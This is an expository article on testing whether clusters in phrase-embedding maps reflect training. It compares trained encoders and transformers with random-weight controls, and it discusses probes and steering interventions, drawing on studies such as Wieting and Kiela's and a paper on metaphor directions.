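The grouping can also come from the word vectors. Many encoders start from vectors such as GloVe's, which already reflect a large amount of text. If "France" and "Japan" have similar vectors, "visited France" and "toured Japan" may end up close together even when the encoder that combines the words is random. A map of these phrases would look meaningful even though the encoder had learned nothing. Cho and colleagues' network learned its word vectors together with its other weights, so it is similarly unclear which part of the network produced the cluster of countries.

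One kind of random encoder is simple enough to work out exactly. Multiply each word's vector eᵢ by the same random matrix W, then average the results:

(We₁ + We₂ + … + Weₙ)/n = W(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

This encoder outputs the average of the word vectors multiplied by a matrix W. If W has independent random entries and turns 300 numbers into 4,096, it typically scales the distances between phrases by the same factor, to within about 1%, so a t-SNE map of the output would usually look much like a map of the plain averages.

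### Random sentence encoders

*No Training Required* (2019) measured how much trained sentence encoders gained over random ones. Wieting and Kiela built three kinds of random encoder on top of pretrained word vectors. One multiplied the word vectors by a random matrix and pooled the results, and the other two were recurrent networks with random weights. For each of ten tasks, they trained only a simple classifier on the encoder's output.

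They compared these encoders with two trained ones. InferSent had learned from annotated sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. SkipThought had trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. The table shows five of the tasks. Scores for the first four are percentage accuracy, and the score for the last is correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

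| Task | Word average | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 77.3 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Product reviews | 78.6 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Type of question | 81.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.7 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 70.5 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 68.9 |

Averaged across all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder. SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. InferSent used the same GloVe vectors as the random encoders, so its lead better estimates how much training the encoder helped.

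The plain average had 300 numbers per sentence, while the random encoders and InferSent had 4,096. A longer vector gives the classifier more features to use, so Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing encoders with random ones of the same size. The extra length matters much less for a map, which depends only on distances.

They also tested what each encoder preserved about a sentence. Using the output of a recurrent network with random weights, a classifier could tell whether two adjacent words had been swapped with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for InferSent and 69.4% for SkipThought. Chance was 50%. A plot that separates phrases by word order, like the one Sutskever and colleagues published, is therefore evidence of training only if an untrained network fails to separate them.

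These results are now mainly of historical interest because both trained encoders date from 2017 or earlier. Later encoders such as Sentence-BERT match human ratings better than word averages do, but ordinary BERT does worse than the averages, so a newer encoder still needs to be compared with them.

### Readable features in random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that random transformers can also appear to contain meaningful features. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors by adding together a few features from a large collection. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, but used only 32 to rebuild each vector.

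The researchers scored each feature by showing a language model examples of text in which the feature was active and asking it to write an explanation of the feature. They then tested whether the explanation helped a language model recognise which words had activated the feature. They did this for trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for versions of the same models with random weights.

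The trained and random models often had similar scores, especially at larger sizes. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. Features could therefore be explainable without training, but only if each word had a consistent vector.

Features in random models tended to respond to one word or a few words, while those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. For example, one feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and sports shoes.

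Other methods distinguish trained models from random ones. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, changed a model's weights slightly to make it prefer, for example, "tall" to "taller" in one sentence, then measured how far the change spread to other words ending in "-er". In trained RoBERTa-large, it spread mainly among words of the same kind, such as comparatives like "taller" or nouns like "teacher". In the untrained model, it spread only between words with shared tokens. Their measure of grouping by kind, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.89 for the trained model and 0.52 for the untrained one. This is good evidence that training created the distinction, although it concerns a grammatical ending rather than the meaning of phrases.

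### The comparison a phrase map needs

To attribute a cluster to training, a researcher should embed the same phrases in at least three ways: with the trained model, with an untrained model of the same design, and with an average of the trained word vectors. A fourth version, with trained word vectors and random weights everywhere else, helps isolate what the encoder learned. The tokens, layer, pooling method and distance measure should be the same across versions where the method allows.

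The results can then be compared by asking what share of each phrase's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space belong to its category. The table gives three invented outcomes for a trained model that scores 70%:

| Embeddings | Shared words explain the cluster | Word vectors explain it | The encoder adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average of trained word vectors | 66% | 67% | 35% |
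| Trained word vectors, random encoder | 65% | 66% | 34% |
| Untrained control | 64% | 20% | 20% |

A phrase encoder could improve on the word average by learning, for example, that "the United Kingdom" is a country, although neither "united" nor "kingdom" names one. If the trained model and the word average score almost the same, the map may still show real learning, but there is no sign that the phrase encoder contributed to it.

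Random weights differ from one draw to the next, so the untrained result should be a range from, say, 20 draws. The size of the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random models whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained model's behaved more like the trained model than that model did before training.

Some accidental neighbours can survive training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the relationships between content words in trained models remained correlated with those in the random starting weights. Only a control with the model's own starting weights would share some of these accidental neighbours, so if the trained model's neighbours match that control much better than one with fresh random weights, some of its arrangement is left over from the random start.

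Researchers should make all the maps with the same t-SNE settings and a PCA start, then have people compare them by eye without knowing which model produced each one. Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can draw strong and weak clusters almost identically, so similar maps wouldn't show that the embeddings are equally well clustered. Researchers should therefore rely more on the neighbour counts and silhouette scores in the embedding space than on the maps.

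### What a probe can show

Even a cluster that training produced may have no effect on the model's output. Researchers often look for information in a model with a probe. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes this as training a simple function on a network's activations to predict some property that people can interpret. A probe for countries and durations might calculate

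score = w · h + b,

where h is a phrase embedding and training sets the weights w and the number b. A positive score means "country" and a negative one means "duration". If the probe also works on new phrases, the embeddings contain information that separates the two groups.

A probe can find a distinction that a map hides, because it can give a high weight to one informative direction and ignore the rest. But it may rely on something that is only correlated with the property it is meant to detect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on word frequency. A probe for countries might rely on capital letters.

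A probe can also learn its task by memorising examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites Voita and Titov, who found an accuracy of 97.5% on a real task and 91.9% on a control task designed to be uninformative about language. Describing the labels with the help of the vectors took 85,000 bits for the real task and 470,000 for the control, so accuracy alone did not show how much harder the control task was for the probe.

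None of these checks can show that the model uses the information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 10 for countries and 0 for durations, and the decoder uses only the second. A map would show two clear clusters and a probe would tell countries from durations perfectly, but changing the first number would never change a translation. This can also happen in practice. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately detected properties that a model didn't need for its task.

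### Testing use by changing the vector

An intervention changes the embedding and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest version subtracts the average embedding of one group from that of the other, then adds the difference to a new embedding:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the group averages and α sets the size of the change. For Cho and colleagues' network, a researcher could add the difference between countries and durations to the embedding of "the past few days", then check whether the decoder gives more probability to French place names. The paper's translation scores suggest that the decoder used the embedding, but not that it used this difference.

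A large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the test also needs a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its chosen direction with random directions of the same length. It also removes that direction by setting every vector's position along it to the average. If removing it has little effect but adding the difference has a large one, the model can respond to the direction but doesn't depend on it.

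In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) took pairs of phrases such as "warm coffee", which is literal, and "warm welcome", which is metaphorical, and turned them into sentences such as "The welcome is warm". A second dataset had metaphorical nouns, as in "The breeze is ice". They gave each model four labelled examples and asked it to label a new sentence as literal or metaphorical.

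To find where the models stored the distinction between literal and metaphorical sentences, the researchers replaced vectors from one sentence with those from another and checked whether the answer changed. Replacing the vector at the full stop strongly affected the answer. They then used PCA to plot the full-stop vectors from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the literal and metaphorical sentences formed two mostly separate groups.

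They then pushed the vectors from one group towards the other, comparing the difference between the group averages with the direction a logistic regression probe had learned. The table shows the effect on Llama's answers, with higher numbers meaning a stronger effect.

| Direction from | Tested on | Towards metaphorical: probe | Towards metaphorical: averages | Towards literal: probe | Towards literal: averages |
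|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Adjectives | 0.051 | 0.471 | 0.038 | 0.227 |
| Nouns | Nouns | 0.041 | 0.449 | 0.025 | 0.195 |
| Adjectives | Nouns | 0.032 | 0.254 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| Nouns | Adjectives | 0.040 | 0.666 | 0.028 | 0.230 |

The difference between averages had a substantial effect, while the probe's direction had almost none. Metaphorical adjectives often describe abstract things, such as a welcome or an idea, so a direction found from adjectives alone might instead separate abstract nouns from concrete ones. That explanation is less likely if the direction also works on the noun dataset, where the literal and metaphorical sentences can have the same subject.

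The direction could still represent the answer "metaphoric" and not the metaphor itself, because the models had to give that answer. Li and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain what an adjective meant, and applied a change five times as large to every token the models generated. Llama explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery" before the change and as "extremely cold and unfriendly" after it.

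A second language model judged how often this worked. Across seven models, the change turned literal explanations into metaphorical ones in 26% to 52% of cases, but turned metaphorical explanations into literal ones in only 3% to 28%. One researcher checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with 79. The results are good evidence that the models can use this distinction, at least in short, simple sentences, but much of the behaviour evidently depends on something else.

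### Why the probe's direction can fail

Suppose the averages of two groups differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, and the variance within each group is 4 in the first dimension and 0.04 in the second. A good probe relies mostly on the second dimension, because the groups overlap less there. Dividing each difference by the variance in that dimension gives the probe's direction, (0.25, 25), or about (0.01, 1) after scaling to length 1. If the model uses only the first dimension, moving 1 unit along the probe's direction changes that dimension by only 0.01, compared with 0.71 for moving 1 unit along the difference between the averages.

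Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two kinds in three language models. They scaled the change along each direction so that all the directions had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for changing the output was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for detecting the concept was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher who finds no effect along a probe's direction should therefore try the difference between averages before concluding that the model ignores the distinction.

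The effect of changing a model's vectors also depends on where the change is made. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a probe could identify a task from a model's vectors with 100% accuracy, but copying the vector at any single position into another prompt never transferred the task. Transfer worked only when the change covered nearly all the relevant positions. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found no clear effect from changing vectors along probe directions in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. That preprint tested changes at only one place in each model, so its results are better evidence against trusting probes than against the models using the information.

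An intervention can also change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on the clusters. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) moved a model's internal vector to the centre of the cluster for another answer. Near the end of the network, moves towards a third answer's centre produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. But moves so close to the output could simply write the new answer into the vector. Rozner and Shain raise a related concern about methods that search for whichever direction has the desired effect, because these methods have found effects even in untrained models. Interventions may therefore need to be tested on an untrained model as well.

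Phrase maps made with mean pooling show an average of token vectors that the model may never calculate, which makes it harder to test whether the model uses the grouping. Adding the same vector to every token moves the average by that vector, but many other changes to the tokens would move it identically and could affect the output differently. The test would be more direct on a map of vectors that the model passes to its next layer.

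### Maps meant only to describe

Whether the model uses the grouping doesn't matter if a map is only meant to describe how the embeddings are arranged, for example to show that country names tend to be neighbours. It also doesn't matter when another program works directly with the distances, as a search engine does when it looks for the text closest to a query.

Even given this reply, a researcher who says that the model learned the arrangement needs an untrained control. Cho and colleagues say that their network "captures" semantic structure, which suggests that it learned this structure, even if they don't claim that the network uses it.

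Researchers can also test a description of the embeddings without testing whether the model uses what it describes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes reversing the usual probe, so that it predicts a model's vectors from known properties of the text. For a phrase map, researchers could first train such a probe to predict each embedding from the phrase's words and length, then add the phrase's category as an input. If the category improved the predictions for new phrases, it would describe something about the embeddings that the words and length didn't.
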